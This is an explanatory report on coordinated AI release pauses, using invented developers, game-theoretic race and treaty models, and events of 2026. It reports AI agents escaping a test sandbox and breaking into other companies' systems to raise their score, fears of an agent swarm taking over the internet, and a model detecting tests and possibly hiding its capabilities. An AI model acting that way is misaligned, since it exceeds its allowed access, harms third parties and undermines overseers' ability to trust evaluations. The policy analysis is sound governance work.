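# Enforcing coordinated release pauses on AI developers of different sizes

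## What a coordinated release pause is and where matters stood in late 2026

In a coordinated release pause, several developers of artificial intelligence (AI) withhold new models from users for a time under a shared condition, usually a level of capability. The pause begins when one developer, usually the one with the strongest model, finds in testing that a new model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks. Every developer in the arrangement then withholds models of that strength until agreed safeguards are in place. Release means making a model available outside the company, either through an online service or as downloadable weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. A company can switch off an online service, but it cannot recall an open-weight model once others have downloaded it.

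No coordinated release pause was in force at the start of December 2026, although the heads of four of the largest AI companies had said in September that development should slow down.

Competition is the reason to coordinate a pause. A company that holds back a finished model alone loses sales and gives its rivals time to catch up. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that experts believe no single company can credibly slow down by itself, since it would risk falling behind less cautious rivals. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026. It later cited the competitive disadvantage of that decision as an argument for common standards, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026).

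### Release, training and internal use

People use the word "pause" for several measures that stop different things. A release pause stops only the last step, the model's release. The developer may still finish training the model, test it, and use it inside the company.

A halt to training takes effect earlier. The company does not start or continue the computing run that produces a new model, but it can go on selling the models it has. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that the company had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post by StanislavKrym (2026) on the forum LessWrong, called this a pause. Amodei called it a delay, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) described stopping or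 pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". The measure did not keep any finished model from users.

A limit on internal deployment restricts how a developer uses a model within the company, including to build the next one. A release pause does not, and this gap is serious because several developers now worry most about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. A leading developer could withhold a dangerous model from the public for six months, use it throughout to write code and run experiments, and have a considerably more dangerous model by the end of the pause.

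A general moratorium is the widest measure because it stops all advanced AI development by everyone it covers. Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for something close to this, a forced pause that would make the most advanced AI illegal. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) proposes resuming development only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States can manage without losing.

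In a unilateral pause, one company stops first and hopes that others follow. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a version in which the company moves its researchers to safety work and to products, and resumes training if nobody joins it. He points out that a unilateral pause is easier to define, because the company can describe it in terms of its own teams and projects, whereas companies in a coordinated pause must first agree on a definition that fits them all. But he concedes that a conditional pause requires the company to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, and that companies seldom act on such evidence.

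### Leaders, followers and outsiders

The leader is the developer with the most capable model, and a follower is any developer behind it. A follower's lag is the time it needs to reach the leader's current capability. An outsider is a developer the pause does not bind because it refused to join, the rule exempts it, or it operates outside the law's jurisdiction.

Four invented developers illustrate these terms. The computing used to train each of their models is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations (1e27 is a 1 followed by 27 zeros).

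| Invented developer | Position | Largest training run | Revenue | Lag behind A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Leader | 1e27 FLOP | $40 billion | none |
| B | Large follower | 5e26 FLOP | $5 billion | 2 months |
| C | Small developer in the same country as A | 3e25 FLOP | $100 million | 6 months |
| D | Releases open-weight models from another country | 8e25 FLOP | $300 million | 4 months |

A pause uses two thresholds. The danger threshold is the test result or level of capability that triggers the pause, such as a model completing a simulated attack on a company network without human help. The coverage threshold is the measure of size or capability that determines which developers the rule binds. Suppose a rule covers every developer that has used more than 1e26 FLOP to train a model. Of the invented developers A, B, C and D, the rule binds A and B. C and D fall below the coverage threshold,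 and the law of A's country might not reach D anyway.

Suppose that invented developer A's newest model crosses the danger threshold on 1 January and that the lags stay as they are. Invented developers B, D and C then have models of the same strength at the beginning of March, May and July respectively. D gets there four months after A with less than a tenth of A's computing and less than one per cent of its revenue. Size and distance from the frontier are different quantities, so a rule that measures only one of them can miss a developer who matters because of the other.

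### Coordination by rule and by compliance

Developers can coordinate a release pause by rule or by compliance. In coordination by rule, a binding rule with a penalty applies to them whether or not they agreed to it. In coordination by compliance, they choose to follow a shared norm or a standard that the leader has set.

A pause set by national law reaches different developers than one based on a shared norm. A national law can compel hypothetical developer C, which may not want to join, but it has little power over hypothetical developer D, which is abroad. A shared norm could in principle include D if its managers wanted to take part, but it can't bind anyone who changes their mind.

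Governments have already held back particular models. Nolan described how, in the two months before the end of July 2026, the Trump administration restricted frontier systems and released them selectively. Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to postpone the general release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, because officials saw capabilities in it like those that had prompted the action against Anthropic. These actions resembled a danger threshold applied to two competitors in turn, but they were not a coordinated pause, because officials dealt with each company separately. In Nolan's account, they also did so with few rules and little transparency, so a third developer could not have known in advance which capabilities would lead to restrictions.

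### How far apart the real developers are

How long a pause can last before followers catch up depends on how far behind they are, and estimates of that gap are rough. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months. Amodei said in November that a few months at most usually separate one American AI company from the next and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. His figures deserve more caution than Epoch AI's because he gave them in passing to show that a six-week delay was a real sacrifice, and a short lead makes the sacrifice look larger. The two sets of figures are still compatible, since his six to twelve months is a usual upper limit and Epoch AI's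 estimate covers open-weight models, not Chinese models as a group.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much weaker the follower's model is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews in the autumn and estimated, according to WPXI, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. When progress doubles in speed, a follower four months behind trails by twice as much capability as before, but it still reaches any given danger threshold four months after the leader.

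### From the July letter to the September essay

The idea of pausing AI goes back to at least 2023, but a breach in July 2026 made it a practical matter for AI companies. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had broken out of a closed test during a cybersecurity evaluation, reached the internet and, to raise their score, broken into the systems of at least two other companies, including Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and until then a leading advocate of fast development, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

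A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatories and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it as companies. The signatories included Amodei; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build such tools.

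The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had spoken to many of them and told Nolan that they did not want a pause, only the option of one with a third party's support. Their reasons for signing differed a good deal. In The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google says deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good; he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, wanted the developers to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. The letter is therefore good evidence that people inside the companies felt unable to slow down alone, but weak evidence that they would accept any particular pause.

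Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He worried that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly that summer, and that the agents in the July breach had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that in six to twelve months a stronger swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, not that they halt training. Outside evaluators would confirm that the companies had done this work.

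His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- Embedded evaluators: each frontier company gives a team of outside assessors lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and can report incidents. Banking supervisors who work inside banks are the precedent. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, without waiting for others.
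- Coordination among democracies: companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some forms of this are legally difficult and need government support.
- Global coordination: the United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

For the last step, Amodei proposed starting small, with a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons and compulsory testing of powerful models before release. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement might follow. The Indian Express reported that he thought a full global pause was unlikely because it would be extremely hard to verify.

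A release pause would fit most naturally into the step among democracies. Amodei hoped that slowing down would provide "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities. But he also wrote that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects will pull ahead, and in November he estimated that this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. A slowdown of a year or two would therefore use up the whole lead, unless China slowed as well or the lead grew. Amodei wants to increase the lead through export controls on chips and action against unauthorised distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Lifland instead concludes from the same short lead that an agreement with China is probably unavoidable, because he believes that making the risk very small takes many years of slowdown. A release pause on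 its own would use up less of the lead than a halt to training, since the leader keeps building while it waits, but for the same reason it would also provide less safety.

Rivals replied within hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, posted "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at half past twelve that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote in the evening that the direction was correct and that the details needed working through. Mark Zuckerberg's Meta was not among the four companies in Berkowitz's account.

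Only Altman added a commitment. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reproduces, he called independent evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and promised that OpenAI would have them too. He did not promise to hold back a model if a developer reached a dangerous capability. The lawsuit in the headline, which four paying subscribers filed within a week, alleges that the public agreement itself broke antitrust law.

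President Donald Trump rejected the call for a slowdown. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed his pushback among the main obstacles, along with the profit motive and competition at home and abroad. They wrote that the White House does not want the country to lose its edge over China. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that the call had been a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour the leading companies. The challenge has some force, since the companies could slow down at any time, but it ignores the July signatories' point that a company that holds back bears the disadvantage while its rivals do not.

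### The position at the start of December 2026

By early December the companies had proposed several common limits but agreed on none. On 22 November Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to cross certain levels of capability until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. This shared danger threshold would stop development rather than release. He suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as part of the yardstick. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) noted that the proposal did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no other developer that had agreed to the proposal.

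On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, repeated the call for shared standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The same day, Amodei published an outline for legislation that would, among other measures, block the training or deployment of models whose capabilities exceed their safeguards. Both documents are proposals, and Anthropic's six-week delay binds only Anthropic.

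The agreement that does join several developers is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their representatives met administration officials on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January date. None of the listed commitments requires a company to hold back a model.

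## Why developers outside a pause weaken it

Even if the six companies that signed the White House accord promised to hold back dangerous models, every other developer could go on releasing. These outsiders would win customers who want a stronger model than the participants will sell. They would also catch up while the participants waited, and could then release the same capability the participants were withholding. Participants who expected this might leave early or never join.

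### How much delay a pause buys

Let P be the length of a pause and L the lag of the nearest outsider, both in months from the day the leader's model crosses the danger threshold. Suppose that the leader would otherwise have released on that day, and that the outsider releases as soon as it can. If P is shorter than L, the pause ends before any outsider has caught up, and the public gets the capability P months late. If L is shorter, the outsider releases first, and the public gets the capability only L months late. The delay is the smaller of the two numbers:

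delay = min(P, L)

In an invented example with four developers, A pauses alone for three months. B is two months behind and keeps working, so it releases a model as strong as A's after two months, and A's three-month pause delays models of that strength by only two. If B joins the pause, the nearest outsider is D, which is four months behind and can't catch up before the three months end. A nine-month pause by A and B would fail in month 4, when D publishes its model's weights. Even if D also joined, C would catch up in month 6.

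| Invented developers in a nine-month pause | Nearest outsider | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 2 months |
| A and B | D | 4 months |
| A, B and C | D | 4 months |
| A, B and D | C | 6 months |
| A, B, C and D | none | 9 months |

Adding C to a pause by A and B does not lengthen the delay while D stays outside. Even if C's government passed a strict law and enforced it perfectly, the capability would still become public in month 4. Adding a developer lengthens the delay only if every developer with a shorter lag already takes part.

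Once a pause lasts longer than the time outside developers need to catch up with the participants, each further month costs the participants sales without delaying the capability any further. Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag therefore implies that a pause without the developers of those models can delay a capability by at most about four months, however long the pause lasts.

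Whether a pause can resume after a release also depends on the type of release. If hypothetical developer B releases a model through an online service, it can later withdraw the model and the pause can resume. The pause can't resume after D releases its model's weights, because D can't withdraw the copies others have downloaded.

All of this assumes that developers keep working at a constant speed. If D doubled its speed on the first day of the pause, it would arrive after two months instead of four. More chips could have that effect, and so could AI tools that speed up D's own research. Theft of the leader's weights would cut the lag to almost nothing. Distillation also shortens a lag, but a release pause makes it harder because outsiders cannot easily train on the outputs of an unreleased model. Followers that normally learn from the leader's releases might slow down during a pause, and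 export controls on chips would slow some of them further. An outsider that reached the dangerous level might also choose not to release, for example because it feared lawsuits. L is best read as the earliest date at which an outsider could release, with a wide margin of error on both sides.

### Lost sales and lost leads

What the leader loses depends on whether a pause stops release or development. Suppose developer A, which is two months ahead of developer B, withholds its new model for three months from 1 January but keeps training, while B stays outside the pause. At the end of March A is still two months ahead, but it has lost sales. In January and February nobody sells anything stronger than A's existing model, so A forgoes only the extra revenue the new one would have earned. In March B offers a better model than A's existing one, which gives A's customers a reason to leave.

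A earns about $3.3 billion a month, roughly eight times B's $420 million. If A lost some of its business to B, B's revenue would therefore grow by about eight times the percentage that A lost. For example, if 10% of A's business moved to B, A would lose about $330 million a month and B's revenue would rise by about 80%.

If A also stops development, B catches up at the beginning of March and is a month ahead when A resumes in April. By then, D is within one month of A, and C is within three. A has lost its lead as well as the sales. It has also lost some of its power to start another pause, because B will now be the first to find the next dangerous capability. A leader that pauses only release avoids losing its lead this way, though the risk from internal deployment remains.

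### How an expected release unravels a pause

Participants who expect an outsider to release may release before it does. Suppose two hypothetical developers, A and B, have agreed to pause for nine months, and both know that an outsider, D, will publish its weights in month 4. Holding back after that delays nothing, so their pause effectively ends in month 4. Suppose also that each values a month of delay at $100 million, because an accident would hurt its own business, and could earn an extra $150 million by releasing before the other.

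Two weeks before D's release, waiting protects only about $50 million of value for A, so A would do better to release. The same holds at any time after month 2.5, when less than a month and a half of delay is left to protect. B can predict this, so it treats month 2.5 as the end of the pause and plans to release shortly after month 1. A can predict that too, so the pause never begins.

Real managers rarely reason through so many steps, and a penalty of more than $150 million for early release would make the first step fail. Without such a penalty, D can end the cooperation between A and B even if it makes no threat and perhaps has never heard of their agreement.

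### Why developers stay outside

Economists know this difficulty from environmental treaties and call it free riding. A country that cuts its pollution pays the whole cost, while other countries share the benefit, so each would prefer the others to make the cuts. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) examines what agreements can achieve when no third party can enforce them. In both of its models, one of a single decision and one of an endlessly repeated game, such agreements could improve matters only a little.

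In a simplified version with ten equal developers, each developer that pauses loses 2.5 but gives all ten, itself included, a benefit of 1. A developer that pauses alone has a net loss of 1.5, so it doesn't pause. If all ten pause, each gains 10 and loses 2.5, for a net gain of 7.5.

But a pause by all ten developers is not stable. If one leaves, the other nine still gain from pausing, so they continue. The developer that left now gets 9 without pausing, more than the 7.5 it got as a member. The same reasoning applies to groups of nine, eight, and so on down to four, where each member gets 1.5 but would get 3 by leaving.

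With three members, each gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If one left, the remaining two would get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 each, so they would end the pause and the one that left would get nothing. All three therefore stay. No outsider wants to join, because it gets 3 without pausing and would get only 1.5 as a fourth member. The stable group therefore has three of the ten developers. Together the ten receive 22.5, less than a third of the 75 they would receive from a full pause.

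The three stay together because each knows that the others will stop pausing if it leaves. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes this as a carrot and a stick, because members do more when a country joins and less when one leaves, although doing less hurts them too. A larger group can't make the same threat, because it would keep pausing after one member left. If the cost of pausing rises to 9.5, a group of all ten becomes stable, because the pause would end if any member left. But then each gains only 0.5. In this simple version, a large group is stable only when its members have little to gain.

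Real treaties have more members than such models predict. Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, puts the average for environmental agreements at 25 countries and offers an explanation. Many treaties limit emissions but let each country decide how much to invest in clean technology. When an important country stays away, the others sign only a short-term agreement while they wait for it to return. Countries invest less under a short-term agreement, because those with the most clean technology will face the largest demands in the next round of talks. The absent country suffers from the lower investment too, so it has a reason to take part.

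Participants in an AI pause could copy the tactic by committing for only one month at a time while an important developer remained outside the pause. This would work only if the short commitment hurt that developer. The hypothetical developer D would probably not mind, since it could keep winning users in the meantime.

AI developers also differ greatly in size, which makes free riding worse. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that the largest member of a group, which receives the largest share of a common benefit, may provide that benefit while the small members leave the work to it. He and Richard Zeckhauser applied the idea to NATO in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) and found that larger members tended to spend a higher share of their income on defence. Chen and Zeckhauser found that larger nations likewise pledged much more in proportion to their national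 income for the Paris climate conference.

The invented developers have very unequal incentives to join a pause. An accident that shut down the AI market for a year would cost A $40 billion and D $300 million, so a pause that lowered the probability of such an accident by one percentage point would be worth $400 million to A and $3 million to D. If D stayed outside, it could compete for A's and B's customers while they had no new model to offer. Winning just one per cent of their combined revenue would bring D $450 million, more than it earns now. A small NATO member could save money by contributing little, but a small AI developer that stays outside a pause can also gain customers because its larger competitors are holding back.

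Kolstad (2011) studied groups whose members care somewhat about how the others fare, and found that groups of similarly endowed members were more likely to be stable than very unequal ones. Members of unequal groups, Kolstad added, may have to pay one another to keep the group together. Negotiators can also let an agreement take effect only once enough developers have joined, so that staying out might prevent the pause altogether, or they can penalise outsiders. Members of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer threatened non-members with trade restrictions, and *Earth stewardship* credits this threat with part of the treaty's success.

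### Racing for a single prize

Treaty models leave out speed. An AI developer that skips precautions may gain a permanent lead, whereas a country that keeps polluting does not win a race by doing so. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

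A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If all teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To win, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 60 per cent. With a lead of 0.5 or more, it takes every precaution.

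In this model, a rival increases the danger only if it is close enough to make the leader reckless. Extra teams raise the risk because they make a close rival more likely. When enmity and the maximum capability are both 1, the risk of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to test a way of lowering enmity. Under a windfall clause, developers promise to give a large part of any enormous profits to good causes, so losing the race matters less. Suppose the winner gives away half its prize, and developers value money spent on those causes 60 per cent as much as money they keep. In the example with a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.64, and the risk of disaster falls from 60 to 36 per cent. Bova and colleagues propose that the promise take effect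 only after every competitor has joined, so a single outsider could block the clause.

Both versions describe a race that ends when one team succeeds. Each team chooses its level of safety once, and only the winner can cause a disaster. In a release pause, followers keep catching up with the leader, and any of them can release a dangerous model. A distant rival is harmless in both versions only because they leave out these followers.

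### When careless habits spread

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who imitate whoever is doing well rather than calculate a perfect strategy. Safe developers pay for precautions and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers pay nothing and move at a higher speed s, but with probability p they suffer a setback and lose everything. The first to finish wins the prize, and two that finish together share it.

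In a short race, the prize is so large that earnings along the way hardly count. Two safe developers each get half the prize. Two unsafe developers also get half each, but they finish s times as fast and lose their winnings with probability p, so their rate of return is s(1 − p) times as high. Both developers are therefore better off if both are safe than if both are unsafe when s(1 − p) < 1, or equivalently when p > 1 − 1/s.

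Even so, safe habits may not spread, because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Imitation favours the strategy with the higher total earnings against both kinds of opponent. A safe developer earns ½ against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns s(1 − p) against a safe one and ½s(1 − p) against another unsafe one. Safe habits therefore spread only if ½ is greater than 1½ × s(1 − p), that is, if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s).

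With s = 1.5, everyone in the model does better by being careless when the risk of a setback is below 33 per cent, and developers are careful without a rule when it is above 78 per cent. Han and colleagues call the range between these thresholds the dilemma zone, where all would do better with restraint but careless habits spread anyway. A binding rule helps in this zone but can do harm below it by holding back development that the model counts as worth the risk. The thresholds stay the same when competitors share in the setback. In a very long race, however, earnings along the way matter more than the prize, and developers may be more cautious than is good for them.

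Retaliation does not solve the problem in a short race, because a careless developer gains a lead before its rival can respond. This is true even of starting out safe and then copying the rival's last move, a strategy that does well in many repeated games. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) therefore let safe developers punish careless ones by slowing them down, though doing so also slowed the safe developers. If the punishment was severe enough to bring both to a standstill, safe behaviour prevailed throughout the dilemma zone. Developers outside a pause would remain a problem if they could not be punished in this way.

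*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models AI developers as a network of competitors. When each developer competed with the same number of neighbours, carelessness spread about as much as it did without a network. When a few developers had many connections and most had few, carelessness became much rarer across almost all combinations of speed and risk, and a small number of influential developers could sway the rest.

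This result gives some hope that followers will copy a careful leader. But the developers are "unequal" only in how many competitors each one faces. They can all reach the same speeds and win the same prize, so the result doesn't show whether a pause can work without a small developer that is six months behind.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard, although both are states rather than developers. Each decides whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence. In the model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe would be bad enough compared with the value of winning, both states pause out of self-interest. If they are almost level and fear a catastrophe less than losing, both race. Under some other conditions, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same.

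Roussel and colleagues use the term "subversion" for the case closest to hypothetical developers A and D. The frontrunner fears a catastrophe and is confident enough of its lead to pause, but the laggard sees a small chance to overtake it and races. An outsider can therefore have good reasons to keep racing even when the leader has good reasons of its own to pause. The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed. Two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so the paper's claim that a moratorium is becoming more plausible deserves some caution, though the subversion case doesn't depend on that claim.

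### A leader that stops and waits

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which responded to the September calls for pacing within two weeks, models two companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety, meaning the state of safety research and of society's preparations, improves at a fixed speed g, which is slower than the companies' full speed. While the stronger company's capability is above the level of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits, and this risk can grow as the gap widens. Each company's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at a lower rate β.

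In one possible outcome, both companies race forever. In the other, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the follower races while it is behind. The leader races until it is a chosen distance above safety, then stops until either safety or the follower catches up. Once the companies are level with each other and with safety, both advance at speed g and the risk disappears. The leader gives up its lead because it expects the follower to stop racing when they are level, so the follower doesn't have to slow down at once. If safety is too far behind at the start, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing.

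Which outcome can last depends on the danger of racing, summed up in one number, the effective hazard:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing can last and permanent pacing cannot.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either can last.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing can last and a race by both companies regardless of circumstances cannot.

Restraint is easier when safety progresses faster, the risk of disaster is higher or companies are more patient. In the middle range, whether each company holds back depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with g = ½, α = 2 and β = 1, which puts the boundaries of that range at 0.5 and 1. They set the effective hazard at 0.9, between the two. Against a rival that never slows down, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down for a while and 0.3448 if it races from the start. It therefore races for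 a gain of about 1.5 per cent, although both companies would earn more if both paced.

The middle range is (1 − g)β wide, so it widens when a rival's progress does more damage to a company's profits. This damage is large where customers switch easily to the strongest model, so a leader's beliefs about its followers matter over a wider range of risks there.

Secrecy makes pacing harder because a company that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them can speed up without its rival noticing. With g = ½, a company that hides its progress for four months gains a lead equal to two months of work at full speed before its rival can respond. At moderate risk, pacing lasts only if the hidden period is short enough, which is an argument for embedded evaluators.

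Armstrong and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, a disaster is least likely when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The results differ because teams that choose only once can respond to news of a close rival only by cutting their precautions. Companies that watch each other over months can use the information to respond to a breach, and the prospect of a response discourages breaches. A coordinated pause is closer to the companies' situation if it has no fixed end date. A known end date, such as D's expected release in month 4, brings back the unravelling described above.

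In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can rely on its follower only because a disaster would ruin both of them and there is no third company. A hypothetical developer D might have a government that would rescue it, or might not believe in the danger. If A and B slowed down and D did not, D would eventually overtake them and bring the risk back. The model with secrecy also treats hidden capabilities as harmless until deployment, so it leaves out the danger that a company's internal models might pose before release.

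### Whether a weak outsider matters

One objection is that a pause can ignore weak outsiders, and the climate literature gives this some support. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* recommends negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters, and Kolstad found that groups of large countries cut pollution more effectively than groups of small ones. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a rival that is far enough behind also has no effect on the leader.

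A single release can make a dangerous capability available to everyone, so even a small developer outside a pause can weaken it. If hypothetical developers A, B and C pause for nine months, but D, a small developer, releases the same capability after four, the delay falls from nine months to four. Climate agreements are less vulnerable to this because emissions add up. If a country that produces 1 per cent of the world's emissions stays outside an agreement, the others can still deal with the remaining 99 per cent.

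D is weak only compared with A's newest model, and the level of capability that makes a model dangerous does not rise when A's models improve. A model that could break into a company network in January can still do so in May, unless the company has improved its defences.

That last condition best supports the reply. If A gives software makers early access to its withheld model, they can find and fix flaws in their software before D publishes its weights, and D's release then does less harm than A's would have done in January. A four-month delay may therefore be valuable even if the participants wanted nine months. A small outsider that offers its model only through an online service also poses less of a threat than D, since it may lack the computing power to serve many users and can still switch the model off.

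If hypothetical developer C is six months behind, it cannot affect a three-month pause. But developers outside the pause have no duty to report their progress, so it is hard to know how far behind they are. A three-month pause by A and B looks safe if D is thought to be four months behind, but if D is only two months behind, it may publish its weights a month before the pause ends.

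## Setting the trigger, the scope and the end of a pause

Developers who want to pause together have to agree on what starts the pause, what they will stop doing, and what lets them start again. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, propose a scheme that covers all three. Under this scheme, a model "fails" if tests show it can do something sufficiently dangerous.

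### Five steps and four versions

1. Evaluation: the developer or an outside organisation tests each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. Individual pause: if a model fails, its developer stops training it and does not release it. The developer does the same with similar models, restricts access to any it has already released, and publishes no related research.
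3. Notice: the developer, an auditor or a regulator tells the other developers, who take the same measures with their own similar models.
4. Investigation: the first developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards. An outside body should probably oversee this work.
5. Resumption: the developers restart once they reach a safety threshold.

The scheme stops training as well as release, but a pause on release alone needs the same five steps. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in who acts.

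| Version | Who runs the tests | Who tells the others | Who enforces the pause | Who ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | Developers or outsiders | Developers, by publishing results | Nobody formally; the public and whistleblowers apply pressure | Each developer |
| Mutual agreement | An auditor | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
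| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Law | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

The version that relies on public pressure is the easiest to start, but Alaga and Schuett like it least because a developer can ignore the pressure when enough money is at stake. A contract adds penalties, but a rich developer can pay them and carry on. With a shared auditor, every developer faces the same tests and thresholds. Alaga and Schuett found this version particularly promising for the near term, and wanted the law to require pauses eventually. The versions also carry different risks under antitrust law.

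This works well only if all developers share a single auditor. If each could choose its own, developers could look for a lenient one, and auditors would have a commercial reason to be lenient. Alaga and Schuett add that with separate auditors, a developer that is behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. They also acknowledge that no empirical evidence yet supports the benefits they expect from the scheme.

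### A test result or a fixed level as the trigger

If the leading developer's test result triggers the pause, nobody has to predict which dangerous capability will appear first, and developers stop only when a real model has shown one. But the leading developer may have reasons to distort the result. For example, a hypothetical developer A could lose billions in sales if its new model fails, so it might train the model to pass the tests. Alaga and Schuett suggest using private test questions and keeping parts of the method secret.

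A developer could also declare a false alarm to hold back its rivals. A developer with nothing ready to sell would be more tempted to do this than one with a finished model, since the latter would be blocking its own release. Alaga and Schuett argue that transparent tests and whistleblower protection would make such a deception risky, because several teams would have to take part. Transparent tests conflict with keeping the test questions secret, but an auditor could resolve this by seeing everything and publishing only the results.

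The model being tested can also distort the result. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, safety testers found that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. A model that detects a test may hide what it can do, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

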